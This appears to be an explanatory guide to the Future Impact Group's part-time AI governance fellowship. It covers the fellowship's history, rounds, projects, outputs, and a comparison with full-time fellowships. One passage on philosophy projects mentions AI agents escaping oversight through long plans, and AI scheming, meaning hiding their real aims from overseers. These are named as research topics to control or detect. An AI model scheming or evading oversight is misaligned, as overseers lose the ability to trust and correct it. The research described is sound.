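# The Future Impact Group (FIG) part-time fellowship as a way into AI governance research

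## What is the Future Impact Group, and how does its fellowship work?

The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a part-time, remote research fellowship on artificial intelligence. FIG started in Oxford in 2023 as a handful of research groups for students. Each fellow now works on one project for about 12 weeks and reports to the project lead, the experienced researcher who proposed it. The projects fall into three areas: AI policy, the use of academic philosophy to make AI systems safer (which FIG calls "Philosophy for Safe AI"), and AI sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

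AI governance research, which FIG files under "AI Policy", is the study and design of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The questions can be quite narrow. FIG's projects have covered why companies release some AI models later in Europe than in the United States, and what a United Nations agency for AI might look like. The work draws on law, economics, computer science and diplomacy, and few newcomers know more than one of these fields. A supervised project gives them a question of manageable size and someone who can point out their mistakes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs its own fellowships, and its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) lists the attractions as a deeper understanding of the field, a network of experts, and a better set of skills and professional profile. The Oxford Group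 on AI Policy, one of FIG's early research groups, similarly told students they could learn, test whether the work suited them, and build "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and track record that help with later jobs. Both organisations were advertising their own programmes. The first reason the Oxford group gave was that its leads wanted more people working on the problems they cared about.

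### From Oxford student groups to a remote fellowship

Suryansh Mehta set up FIG after two degrees at Oxford. He had researched which global health programmes deserved grants, moved to AI safety around the time ChatGPT appeared, and then worked on a textbook about AI risks. According to The Org's *Suryansh Mehta*, a profile in an online business directory, FIG began in August 2023 with five academic research groups.

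The Future Impact Group was then called the Oxford Future Impact Group. On its early website, it addressed "top students" and offered them places in groups under postgraduate, postdoctoral and professional researchers. It particularly wanted postgraduates, but undergraduates with relevant skills could also apply.

Two of the early groups worked on very different subjects but had nearly the same design. The Oxford Group on AI Policy had three project leads, two of them at GovAI and the third a former research assistant there. Oxford Global Priorities Research covered topics far from AI, such as animal welfare and the non-identity problem (whether an act can wrong future people who would never have existed without it). Its leaders were an economist and a philosopher at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Each group put its members in teams of two to five, asked for 5 to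 10 hours a week, and met weekly. Each wanted most members to run a small project of their own instead of assisting on somebody else's. The global priorities group ran a new set of projects every term and caught up over meals, so it plainly expected its members to be in Oxford.

The present fellowship keeps the weekly hours and the short project but no longer requires fellows to be in Oxford. In *Our Vision for FIG*, Mehta and Dawes explain the change by saying that most work on what they regard as the world's most pressing problems is full-time, in person and in a few cities. They believe that many talented people would do such research if they could do it part-time and from home. That is plausible, but FIG's announcements contain no application figures that would let an outsider check it.

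Mehta and Dawes also describe how FIG narrowed its focus. Its early topics ranged from digital minds (also called AI sentience) to global health. The two then settled on Philosophy for Safe AI and AI Policy because they thought these could have an outsized effect on the long-term future. FIG dropped global health, but philosophers still had a place in the programme, and several from the Global Priorities Institute went on to lead projects about AI.

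Luke Dawes is FIG's managing director. Dawes previously taught AI governance to officials from the UN, the EU, the UK government and NATO for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and before that was posted to the Australian embassy in Tehran as a diplomat. Dawes gives no date for joining FIG and speaks of helping to found it, although Mehta had set up the first groups in 2023. Mehta is co-founder and president, and by Spring 2025 he also had a post at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

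The only public record of FIG's funding is an entry by Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. It lists a grant of $219,133 that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended for the "Oxford Future Impact Group" and its research mentorship programme. The entry does not break down how much was spent on staff, events or fellows.

The Future Impact Group's (FIG) remaining links to Oxford are its place of origin, its founder's degrees and some of its project leads. In Spring 2025, FIG's leads for AI Policy included two from the Oxford Martin School, a research school of the university, and its leads for philosophy and AI sentience included five from the Global Priorities Institute. These seven were among 26 named leads, and the rest were at places such as Google DeepMind, GovAI and Carnegie Mellon University. Mehta and Dawes claim no formal tie between FIG and the university, and a lead's job at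 an Oxford institute does not create one. An applicant therefore has no grounds to expect student status, academic credit or an Oxford affiliation.

### How a round runs

FIG runs its fellowship in rounds, each with its own projects and deadline. The Spring 2025 round is the easiest to follow because FIG's *Our Fellowship* includes a dated timetable for it.

Before the application deadline, FIG published fifteen projects in AI Policy and a separate list in philosophy and AI sentience. A typical entry named the project lead and described the question, the sort of person the lead wanted, and what the fellow would produce. Applicants therefore knew whom they would work for and on what before they applied. This also meant that there was no single standard of admission. An econometrician who wanted to measure the AI economy was hardly competing with a philosopher interested in the moral status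 of machines.

Applications opened on 13 February and closed at the end of Saturday 8 March. FIG reviewed them on a rolling basis, encouraged people to apply early, and invited them to ask for an extension if they needed one. Early applicants may have had an advantage on some projects. The Oxford Martin School leads expected one of their projects to begin at the end of February and hoped to circulate the first sections of another by March, but FIG's calendar had fellows starting in April. FIG has not explained how it reconciled these dates.

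Shortlisted applicants interviewed with FIG and the project lead in late March, though it is unclear from the timetable whether this was one interview or two. It makes sense to involve the lead, who would be reading the drafts for the next three months.

Decisions followed in April. Successful applicants joined FIG's online communications platform, met their teams, and started work the same month. FIG had not yet fixed the starting day when it published the timetable, which matters to anyone who has to clear outside work with an employer. Twelve weeks from an April start would end between late June and late July, but several leads planned for longer or left room for an extension. People who missed the round could express interest in a later one.

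During those weeks, the project lead oversaw the research and FIG provided other support. It ran coworking sessions, where fellows worked on their own projects alongside each other, and offered career guidance and help with problems that came up. It also organised research sprints (short periods of concentrated work), guest speakers, networking opportunities, and opening and closing events. FIG held a Research Residency in Spring 2024, where Mehta presented his research, but the 2025 timetable does not include one.

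The value of that support probably depends on the lead. In Spring 2025, one lead at GovAI offered mostly written feedback, about once a fortnight, while one at the Global Priorities Institute had a weekly group meeting in mind. A fellow who hears from a supervisor every two weeks has more use for regular coworking sessions and a FIG contact to write to when the project stalls. FIG does not specify how often the sessions take place or whether they count towards a fellow's weekly hours. If they do, a single one-hour session would take up a fifth of a five-hour week.

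### Rounds and hours since 2023

The Future Impact Group (FIG) advertised its autumn 2024 fellowship round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. FIG sought anyone from students to mid-career professionals and encouraged people to apply even if they doubted they were a fit.

The figures for the Winter 2025 round, which closed to applications in October 2025, come from *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, an entry on an effective altruism opportunities board. A second listing site, andpurpose.world, gives the same deadline and hours, and adds that people anywhere in the world could apply and that research experience was helpful but not mandatory. Individual leads probably set a higher standard than the programme as a whole, since many leads in Spring 2025 wanted postgraduates or people with a research record.

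In early 2026, *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, listed on the same opportunities board, offered a different kind of round. Fellows would work with Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), and with senior staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. The three projects covered insurance and liability for AI, the concentration of power through AI, and military AI. All fellows would write policy reports with Bengio as a co-author, whereas earlier rounds had spread fellows across a couple of dozen leads at unrelated organisations.

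| Round | Application deadline | Areas | Stated hours per week | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Oxford research groups (2023 onwards, exact dates unknown) | Unknown | AI policy; global priorities; other topics | 5–10 | Short projects, termly in the global priorities group |
| Autumn 2024 | 28 September 2024 | AI policy; philosophy, including digital sentience | 5–10 | Not stated |
| Spring 2025 | 8 March 2025 | AI Policy; Philosophy for Safe AI, including AI sentience | 5–10 | 12 weeks |
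| Winter 2025 | 19 October 2025 | AI Policy; Philosophy for Safe AI; AI Sentience | 8 or more | 12 weeks |
| Early 2026, with Yoshua Bengio | 13 February 2026 | AI safety and governance (three projects) | About 10 or more | 12 weeks |

The minimum commitment rose from five hours a week to eight and then to about ten, roughly doubling in under a year. FIG also dropped the upper limit when it changed "5–10 hours" to "8 or more", so a fellow with a job can no longer assume that ten hours is the most FIG expects. FIG has given no public reason for the change. Perhaps leads found that five hours a week was too little to write a paper, but that is a guess.

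The later figures are somewhat uncertain because both entries on the opportunities board carry a notice that AI generated the text. The second listing gives the same hours for Winter 2025, although its writer may have worked from the same material. No second listing supports the Bengio figure, which comes from an unusual round with ambitious co-authored reports and may not reflect FIG's ordinary terms. The older range was never a firm limit either. In Spring 2025, when FIG's general figure was 5 to 10 hours, one technical project called for 15 or more. Applicants to rounds after February 2026 should rely on that round's own notice, and then on the entry for the particular project.

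None of these announcements and listings includes how many people applied, received an offer, started or finished. Without those figures, readers can't calculate an acceptance rate for any round, and any claim that the fellowship is easy or hard to get into is based on impressions. The project lists give only a rough idea of scale. If every AI Policy project in Spring 2025 had taken one fellow, that area alone would have had fifteen, and Google DeepMind's memo-writing project expected to take several. But a lead who found nobody suitable could presumably leave a place empty, and FIG has not reported how many leads did so.

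## What do fellows work on, and which projects fit around a job?

For Spring 2025, the Future Impact Group advertised fifteen AI Policy projects, nine entries in Philosophy for Safe AI and seven in AI sentience. This is the fullest public record of any round. The work varied widely, and one fellow might read moral philosophy for three months while another wrote two briefing notes a week for Google DeepMind.

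Fellows work five to ten hours a week for 12 weeks, which adds up to 60 to 120 hours, or one and a half to three weeks of full-time work. That is little time to learn a new literature and write something worth reading. Some leads had clearly cut their projects to fit these hours, but not all had.

### AI Policy

Mehta and Dawes describe the area as covering broad questions about which policies would keep the benefits of very capable AI while limiting its risks, and whether it is better to compete or cooperate in building it. The projects were more specific. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wanted to measure an economy in which a growing share of activity serves AI systems instead of people. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was writing a playbook for how the US executive branch should react to artificial general intelligence, and preferred people who had worked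 there. Rob Trager and Nick Caputo of the Oxford Martin School needed help with literature reviews, memos for participants and some of the logistics for two meetings on open-source AI.

Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, offered the most freedom. The fellow would choose a governance question, from Anderljung's list of favourites or elsewhere, and run the research from start to finish. Anderljung wanted people who could pick a sensible method, write well, and already knew something about regulation or how institutions make decisions about AI. He would supervise mostly through written comments about once a fortnight, with some meetings to set the direction and introductions where they would help. The fellow could choose the output, although Anderljung preferred applicants to describe it in detail. FIG mentions no pay. In effect, applicants had to write a small research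 proposal before anyone had agreed to supervise it, which is hard for a newcomer but much easier for someone who has been thinking about a question at work for a year.

Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum planned a more tightly defined project on international if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a particular thing happens. For instance, a developer might promise that if tests show its model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until it has better safeguards. AI companies make promises like this in their safety frameworks. Siddiqui and Duan wanted to find out whether such promises could work between states, what a good one would need, and which dangers it should cover.

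They would take advanced undergraduates as well as graduates, provided they could work with minimal supervision and quickly learn about company safety policies and international AI agreements. Each fellow would join one or two other researchers to co-author an exploratory blog post in the first month and a full paper by the end of week 12, though review and publication might run a little later. At the usual hours, each person would have 20 to 40 hours for the blog post, including background reading. The schedule is demanding, but the early post gives fellows something to show if the paper stalls. FIG mentions no pay for this project either.

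The question has become harder since then. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, an early 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy. The company had promised in 2023 not to train any model without first guaranteeing that its safeguards would be adequate. Critics took the change as a sign that competition had outweighed principle. States compete too, so anyone proposing if-then commitments between them now has to explain why governments would keep their promises under similar pressure.

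Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wanted fellows to write short policy memos, each answering a specific question for a decision-maker. Krier might ask how one country regulates government purchases of AI, or how companies' safety policies compare. The fellow would usually have two to seven days to write two to four pages that needed very little editing. Fellows could expect to write about two memos a week. At five to ten hours a week, that leaves two and a half to five hours for each, which is little time even for an experienced researcher. Krier considered general research skills and the ability to learn fast essential, and knowledge of AI policy a strong plus.

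Google DeepMind would pay for the memos, at a rate FIG did not publish, and fellows needed full working rights where they lived. The timing is difficult for anyone with an office job, because Krier ideally wanted the hours spread across the weekdays, with fellows able to respond to urgent requests during GMT business hours.

Suryansh Mehta's project for Longview Philanthropy also involved short documents. Fellows would turn grantmakers' internal analyses into one- or two-page summaries for wealthy donors, explain new legislation, and help with reports on the organisations Longview funds. Mehta wanted persuasive and very careful writers who knew the field and could meet deadlines without close supervision. The project paid £30 to £50 an hour, but only for work as it arose, so fellows could not count on a steady income.

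The donor memos were confidential, so fellows could list the work on a CV and get a reference letter, but they would have no published writing from it to show the next employer. Much of the work was also closer to communications than to research, because Longview's grantmakers had already done the analysis behind the grant summaries. But fellows could continue indefinitely after the 12 weeks, and a strong fit might lead to a full-time role.

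Only the Google DeepMind and Longview projects were definitely paid. FIG said that Julian Jacobs's study of AI's effects on workers "may be funded". For the Winter 2025 round, andpurpose.world lists "Funded" instead of a grant amount. That is weak evidence that any particular project is paid, so applicants may want to ask about the one that interests them.

The topics have shifted somewhat between rounds. In autumn 2024, the Future Impact Group advertised work on UK policy engagement, labour markets, and "compute verification", meaning ways to check how people are using AI chips. In the Winter 2025 round, it listed AI Policy projects under policy and governance, economy, ethics, and society.

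The three projects with Yoshua Bengio and Mila in early 2026 were aimed more directly at people with experience outside AI. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio* lists insurance, economics and defence policy among the backgrounds wanted, and a strong background in AI was helpful but not required. Research on insurance and liability has to address who pays when an AI system causes harm and whether insurers can price the risk, and an underwriter may know more about that than a machine learning researcher. The project on military AI and its safety risks suited people who knew how defence ministries work. The project on concentration of power, about AI helping a few people or organisations gain too much control, less obviously matched a particular profession.

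All three projects included joint sessions with FIG and Mila. If those sessions kept to Montreal office hours, they would fall in the afternoon and evening in Britain, which might fit around a job there more easily than morning meetings.

### Philosophy for Safe AI and AI sentience

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Elliott Thornley of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute uses it to design artificial agents, an approach called constructive decision theory. He offered to supervise projects on several topics in this area. One was whether training agents to be impatient could keep them under control. An agent that cares mostly about the near future has less to gain from a long plan to escape oversight, though it could still do damage quickly. Another was how to detect scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it.

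Thornley wanted fellows with a good understanding of decision theory and AI safety. They would aim to write a blog post first, and might then co-author a paper with Thornley if things went well. The Future Impact Group lists no meeting schedule or pay for this project. Starting with a blog post suits someone with a job, because a post can make one argument well without a full literature review.

Other philosophy projects needed technical skills or a lot of preparation. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation already had most of a theory of how threats differ from offers, and wanted someone to test it in experiments with AI agents. Chi Nguyen, an independent researcher, and two co-leads at Carnegie Mellon University were considering putting together a collection of good and deliberately flawed critiques of philosophical arguments, to train an AI system to tell the good from the flawed.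 Philosophers who knew little of the relevant decision theory could apply if they had a good record in another technical field and would do 15 hours of reading beforehand, which would take three weeks at five hours a week.

Patrick Butlin, also at the Global Priorities Institute, led one of the most manageable projects in AI sentience. He wanted to know what philosophers have said about how agency affects a being's moral status, which determines how others ought to treat it. Agency includes having desires, making plans and reflecting on one's values. If those features matter morally, some future AI systems might deserve protection because of them.

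The project suited graduate students with a strong background in ethics who could search the literature on their own. They would choose the most promising lines of argument and write a summary, probably of 8 to 15 pages, by the end of the 12 weeks. Butlin accepted from the start that one project could not cover all the relevant ideas, so the task was a realistic size for 60 to 120 hours. FIG mentions no pay. The summary would inform Butlin's own research, and a good fellow might be invited back later in 2025. Exceptional work could lead to a co-authored paper, but a competent summary might never be published under the fellow's name, which is a drawback.

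Other leads left more of the choice to applicants. Futerman (2025), in *Gideon Futerman's Quick takes*, called for more work on how the future could go well if most of the beings that matter morally are digital. Bradford Saad, a FIG project lead, replied by inviting applications for a project on such questions, and was open to applicants' own ideas.

By early 2026, the Digital Minds Newsletter listed FIG mentors in AI sentience from Anthropic, the Australian National University and several specialist research groups. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy had started three FIG projects, which covered research ethics for digital minds, what it would mean for digital minds to have bodies, and how to tell where one digital mind ends and another begins.

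Some funding has also been available for people who want to continue. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 24 July 2026, offered living stipends for a few months to a year to people moving into work on digital minds. FIG fellows who wanted to keep working with their mentor on the subject could apply, and FIG was to help review the applications. Fellows can no longer apply, but the call shows that at least one funder saw a FIG project as a possible first step towards a longer-term role.

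### How part-time is "part-time"?

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had two very different openings. One was in technical safety research and asked for at least 15 hours a week from people who had taken several deep learning courses and co-authored a conference publication. Alongside a full-time job, that would fill two seven-and-a-half-hour days every weekend for 12 weeks. The Future Impact Group wrote that this work usually leads to a paper at a top machine learning conference.

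The same organisation wanted writers for magazine-style articles of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Each would take at least 20 hours, and writers had to produce one a month, ideally one a fortnight. That is about five hours a week at the monthly pace and ten at the fortnightly pace, so a fast writer could fit it around a job.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, was mainly interested in offering full-time roles, even though FIG listed its entry under 5 to 10 hours a week. It wanted people with several first-author papers at leading conferences, or years of experience at a company building the most advanced models.

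### What to check before applying

An applicant with a job should first ask the lead when the work has to happen. Saad planned a weekly group meeting, and Trager and Caputo wanted someone free for occasional meetings as well as the events themselves. The applicant should also ask which time zone the meetings will follow and whether a fellow can miss one. Some tasks may need a quick turnaround, and ten free hours at the weekend won't help with a memo due on Thursday. The lead's figure for weekly hours matters more than FIG's general one, and someone whose job has busy periods should ask what happens if they can do only two hours one week.

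Leads often wanted people who needed little guidance, and beginners should expect to get little. Another of Hammond's projects was about what AI governance could learn from the regulation of automated trading. Hammond warned that fellows must know economics, finance or law because Hammond was not an expert in those fields. A financial lawyer could contribute a lot but would have to find someone else to check the legal analysis. Hammond did offer to introduce fellows to experts.

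Credit is easier to settle before the work starts. Hammond said the fellow on a project defining "cooperative intelligence" would be a primary author of the report, while Butlin promised less. Nguyen warned that the team might publish only part of its results, because the work might also help people build more capable AI and because a test loses value once public. An applicant who needs a writing sample should therefore ask what they will be allowed to show, and to whom.

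Fellows also have to protect their employer's confidential information. A civil servant can't put unpublished government plans into a memo for an AI company, and payment from that company could be a conflict of interest even if the memo contains nothing secret. Anyone in this position should get their employer's permission before accepting, including for unpaid work if their contract requires it. People on work visas should also check whether they may take a second paid job.

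Finally, applicants should ask what their project will have produced by the end of week 12. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, sensibly planned for a fellow to read widely in the first month, outline a paper in the second, and begin writing in the third. The fellow would finish the paper after the fellowship, alone or with Dung. Lifland expected the full executive-branch playbook to take three to six months, although smaller pieces could be done sooner. Either timetable works for someone who can continue after the fellowship, but a person who has promised their family or employer to stop after three months needs a smaller project.

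### A lawyer choosing between two projects

Suppose a lawyer in London advises technology companies on British and EU regulation. She works normal office hours and has seven hours a week to spare, on two weekday evenings and Saturday morning. She is deciding between Krier's memos and another of Anderljung's projects, on whether and why AI models come out later in the UK and EU than in the United States.

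The memos would suit her because she is used to answering narrow questions quickly, she could explain procurement rules without much preparation, and she would be paid. But two memos a week would leave her three and a half hours for each, and she can't take urgent requests while working for clients. Her firm might also object to her doing paid work for Google DeepMind, particularly if the firm acts for a competitor.

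For the release-delay project, Anderljung wanted someone who knew technology regulation, could separate fact from speculation, and could lead the research with little oversight. She can do this work in the evenings, and fortnightly written comments won't clash with client calls. She might spend her 84 hours on a timeline of releases (20 hours), the competing explanations for any delays (25), a draft with recommendations for regulators (25), and revisions (14). To stay within those hours, she should cover perhaps ten major releases rather than all of them. Her firm would still need to check for conflicts of interest, since its clients may include companies whose decisions she would be writing about.

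She should choose the release-delay project if she can do without the money and Anderljung agrees to the smaller scope. The memos would also be a reasonable choice if she were self-employed and could keep some time free each weekday, especially if she wanted to find out whether she liked policy work before spending three months on one question.

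## What have fellows produced, and where have they gone afterwards?

When the Future Impact Group (FIG) advertised its autumn 2024 round, it said past participants had written blog posts for think tanks and co-authored papers "under consideration" at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Participants had also written confidential policy memos to support meetings with American, European and Chinese companies that rent out computing power. It also said alumni had received offers from OpenAI, GovAI and what it called "the UK's AI Policy Team".

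These claims are vague, though they may well be true. A paper under consideration has only been submitted, and both conferences reject most submissions. FIG did not give the papers' titles, so outsiders can't check whether they were accepted. It also didn't say whether the offers were for permanent jobs, internships or other fellowships. GovAI staff have led FIG projects, so a GovAI offer may have come through a lead who already knew the fellow's work. That would be a real benefit of the fellowship, but it would depend heavily on who the lead is.

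The offers are also hard to judge without knowing the number of fellows, because three offers would be impressive for a group of 15 but not for a group of 150. Some of the fellows who got offers might have got them without the fellowship.

### A paper that credits FIG

The clearest published result is *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025), a paper on what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by comparing suppliers, negotiating a price and placing the order. Sharp and colleagues credit FIG and the Cooperative AI Foundation with supporting the work.

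The paper shares its name with a project that two of its four authors, Lewis Hammond and Iason Gabriel, led in FIG's Spring 2025 round. The other two, Matthew Sharp and Omer Bilgin, were probably the fellows, though the authors do not confirm this. Sharp is the first and corresponding author, who usually does much of the writing.

In the original project description, the Future Impact Group worried that people with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate or exploit everyone else in ways that would be hard to regulate. Sharp and colleagues drew on earlier research about unequal access to technology, the economics of AI, and experiments with groups of agents to build a framework with three parts: availability, quality and quantity. They collected no new data.

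Suppose a tenant and a large landlord both want to use AI agents to negotiate the rent. Availability is whether the tenant can get an agent, afford it and work out how to use it. Quality covers how well each agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which outside databases and services it can use. Quantity matters because the landlord might run hundreds of agents at once, while the tenant can pay for only one.

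Sharp and colleagues argue that this divide differs from earlier ones, such as unequal access to the internet, because agents act on people's behalf. Someone with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a better tool. Agents may also compete directly with each other, so a negotiation's outcome could depend less on the skill of the people involved.

The paper does not conclude that inequality must grow. Cheap agents could help people claim benefits, spot deceptive prices and get advice that used to require an expensive professional. Having more agents doesn't always help, because agents that are too similar mostly duplicate each other's work. A few varied but weaker agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one. Much depends on prices, on who controls the services that agents need, and on whether governments provide agents to people who can't afford them.

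One of their proposals is "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They don't specify how good that is or what distribution of agents would be fair. They also want researchers to measure how agent use varies with income and region, and how much worse free agents are than paid ones. Until someone measures this, the framework is a sensible list of what to look for but offers little evidence of how large the problem is.

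The Spring 2025 round would have ended by late July, but Sharp and colleagues released their paper in October and dated a revised version 28 August 2026. A fellow with a job who wants to be an author may therefore need to keep some evenings free well after the fellowship ends.

### Two papers that resemble FIG projects

Two other papers closely match projects from Spring 2025, but neither mentions FIG in its affiliations or acknowledgements. Fellows may have contributed to either one. It would be a mistake to count these papers among the fellowship's results without confirmation from an author or FIG.

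Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, led a FIG project to help build a model of AI consciousness. Fellows were to compare the mental capacities of AI systems, humans and animals, and design tests for those capacities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) later presented a model of this kind, which combines 13 views about consciousness. On one view, consciousness arises when a system broadcasts information widely among its parts, and on another, the best evidence of it is resemblance to living organisms.

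The model also lists 206 properties that might count as evidence, such as whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each property, and the researchers filled in the obvious answers themselves. The model then raises or lowers the probability of consciousness separately under each view, because a property that matters a lot on one view may be irrelevant on another. Finally, it averages the results, giving more weight to the views experts find more plausible.

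The researchers found that the evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024 (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), but not decisively. It was much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and very strongly favoured it in humans. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities at face value. The figures for humans and chickens looked too low, and the weights came from a pilot study for which the team had approached only about 30 experts.

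*The Economist* used the model with updated data in August 2026, so any fellows who worked on it contributed to work that was widely read. Four of the paper's six authors were at Rethink Priorities, and the paper doesn't identify anyone as a fellow.

The other paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), reviews the literature on each of the usual stages of managing risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, from planning through to reducing the risks. It sorts the problems into three groups: those where experts lack a scientific consensus, those where AI companies' practices clash with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it properly. For example, a developer ought to consider how people might misuse a system as well as its intended uses, but most organisations do not list possible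 misuses systematically. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions, leaving those to the people closest to each problem.

Rob Trager of the Oxford Martin School, a co-author, had offered a FIG project on a research agenda for AI risk management. Fellows were to review the literature, survey experts and turn a complicated field into clear diagrams. According to FIG, the team hoped to publish in April 2025. If this paper came from that project, it appeared about a year late. The paper by Ziosi and colleagues has 29 authors, so an employer could learn little from the author list about what any one person did. A fellow on a paper like this would benefit from asking the project lead for a reference that describes their contribution.

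Other leads planned publications, including the leads of the projects on if-then commitments and algorithmic trading in 2025 and of the reports with Yoshua Bengio in 2026. Such plans often change, so anyone considering a similar project should ask the lead what their previous project produced and whether its fellows were named as authors.

### What fellows and leads expected

FIG reported in 2024 that past participants said the fellowship had given them research experience, a clearer sense of direction and lasting professional contacts. It did not name or quote them, and an organisation looking for applicants is most likely to mention participants who were satisfied.

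At the start of the fellowship, one fellow on the New York University team studying digital minds described how the team planned to divide its work. The fellow would focus on research ethics rules for AI systems that might be conscious, based on existing principles for research on people and animals, and would also comment on the team's other two projects. The team expected to publish a practical report. It was too early for the fellow to judge the supervision or know whether the report would appear, but the plan suggests that fellows on a team can learn about more than their own topic.

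FIG's announcements include no stalled projects or fellows who left early, though there have probably been some, since the research is part-time and often unpaid. Several leads warned applicants about the risk. Hammond, who wanted to work out which cooperative skills in AI systems could also be used to manipulate people, was not sure the project would lead to a paper and expected it to be "slow and unenjoyable" for anyone who disliked turning messy ideas into formal models. Chi Nguyen said the plan to train AI systems on philosophical arguments was at an extremely early stage, and Lucius Caviola, who studies public opinion about digital minds, called the timeline for new surveys very uncertain.

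Applicants who need a finished piece of writing should take such warnings seriously, but those who mainly want to find out whether they like research might still learn a lot from a project that fails.

### Why it is hard to tell how much the fellowship helps

Much of the work is confidential, including the donor memos for Longview and the earlier memos for meetings with cloud computing companies. Counting FIG's publications would miss this work even if it changed an important decision, but outsiders can't assume that it did. FIG could help by publishing how many memos fellows completed and how often recipients asked for more, without revealing the memos' contents.

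Selection is a bigger problem, because FIG and the leads choose applicants they think will do well. The Center for AI Safety, for example, wanted fellows on its technical projects to have a conference paper already. If a fellow had one, the fellowship may have had little to do with the next.

Following applicants who only just missed out would be more informative. Suppose FIG accepted 20 people and rejected 20 others it rated almost as highly. If six fellows and five rejected applicants were working in AI governance a year later, the fellowship probably made little difference to their careers. If the figures were ten and two, it would look much more valuable. FIG already collects the applications, so a follow-up survey would not be expensive, but FIG would need to combine results from several rounds because the groups are so small.

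Job offers are also a poor measure of the fellowship's value to people who never meant to leave their job. A civil servant might use what they learned to write better AI policy in their current post, and an engineer might discover that they don't enjoy policy research. Both would have spent their time well, but neither would appear in a list of alumni who joined OpenAI.

### Funding for a next step in digital minds

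One documented route onwards is Longview Philanthropy's 2026 career development fellowships, which fund work on digital minds. Longview's examples of suitable candidates included participants in FIG and in MATS, another research mentoring programme. FIG was also to introduce successful applicants to people in the field.

Longview's funding was separate from the FIG fellowship, and FIG participants had to apply like everyone else. Longview would set each stipend based on the fellowship's length, the local cost of living and the person's experience. Recipients could use it for graduate study, an unpaid internship or a period between jobs, and Longview would also pay for them to attend an annual summit at New York University. It gave priority to people who could not easily do the work without its support. Applicants had to explain how they would spend the time and what they might do afterwards,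 which would be easier for someone who had just finished a FIG project and had a mentor willing to keep working with them.

Longview wanted applicants interested in digital minds, ideally ones who understood how the subject relates to the risk AI poses to humanity's survival, and general work on AI governance did not qualify. There was still some room for people with a policy background. zdgroff (2026), in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, announced the call for Longview and expressed more interest than the year before in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or seem to. The suggested topics included if-then commitments and outside auditors. A fellow who had studied if-then commitments between states could have proposed applying them to the treatment of AI systems, but one who had worked only on late AI releases in Europe would have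 found it harder to make a case.

Longview's interest in FIG participants is a good sign, though it is not fully independent. Mehta had posts at both organisations in 2025, and FIG was to help review applications that could include some from its own fellows. Longview did not explain in the call how it would handle that conflict. It published the call before choosing anyone, so the call can't show whether any FIG fellow received the money.

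Longview may well offer something similar again, since an earlier round, announced in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, included "Career Transition Fellowships" with much the same support. But another round is too uncertain for someone starting a FIG project now to give up a salary in expectation of it.

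## How does it compare with full-time fellowships for someone who keeps a job?

Full-time fellowships in AI governance, such as GovAI's seasonal fellowships and the AI Policy Fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), last about as long as FIG's but take at least four times as many hours. Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce is more like FIG's fellowship because it is remote and part-time.

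### What each programme offers

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* has the most recent London terms: £12,000 for three months of full-time work in the office, plus travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays the same. Applied fellows work on a project proposed by GovAI or a partner organisation, such as planning a series of events or designing a course for policymakers. Research fellows choose their own topic. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, they explore the field for two weeks, settle on a proposal with a supervisor, then meet them weekly. GovAI will run both tracks again from 7 June to 27 August 2027, but applications closed on 22 November 2026.

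IAPS pays more and lets people work remotely. Its next round runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists stipends of $18,000 for Fellows and $24,000 for Senior Fellows, plus $3,000 for anyone based in Washington or London. Everyone, including remote fellows, has to spend the first two weeks in Washington, and IAPS helps pay for travel and accommodation. The previous round, from 1 June to 21 August 2026, had a similar residency from 1 to 12 June. Its widely advertised stipend of $22,000 was only for Senior Fellows. Ordinary Fellows got $15,000, according to Opportunities for Africans, a listings site, and a Rutgers University jobs page.

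Arcadia's programme is unpaid. In the autumn round, participants work at least eight hours a week for 12 weeks, in a team of four with a team leader and an outside expert who directs the research (Ogar, 2026, *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce 2026*). The experts come from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and GovAI. Shortlisted applicants read the project briefs and apply for the ones that suit them.

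| | FIG | GovAI (London) | IAPS | Arcadia Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 5–10 until Spring 2025; later rounds 8 or more, then about 10 or more | Full-time | Full-time, with a few part-time places | 8 or more |
| Location | Remote | London, in person | Washington, London or remote; first two weeks in Washington | Remote |
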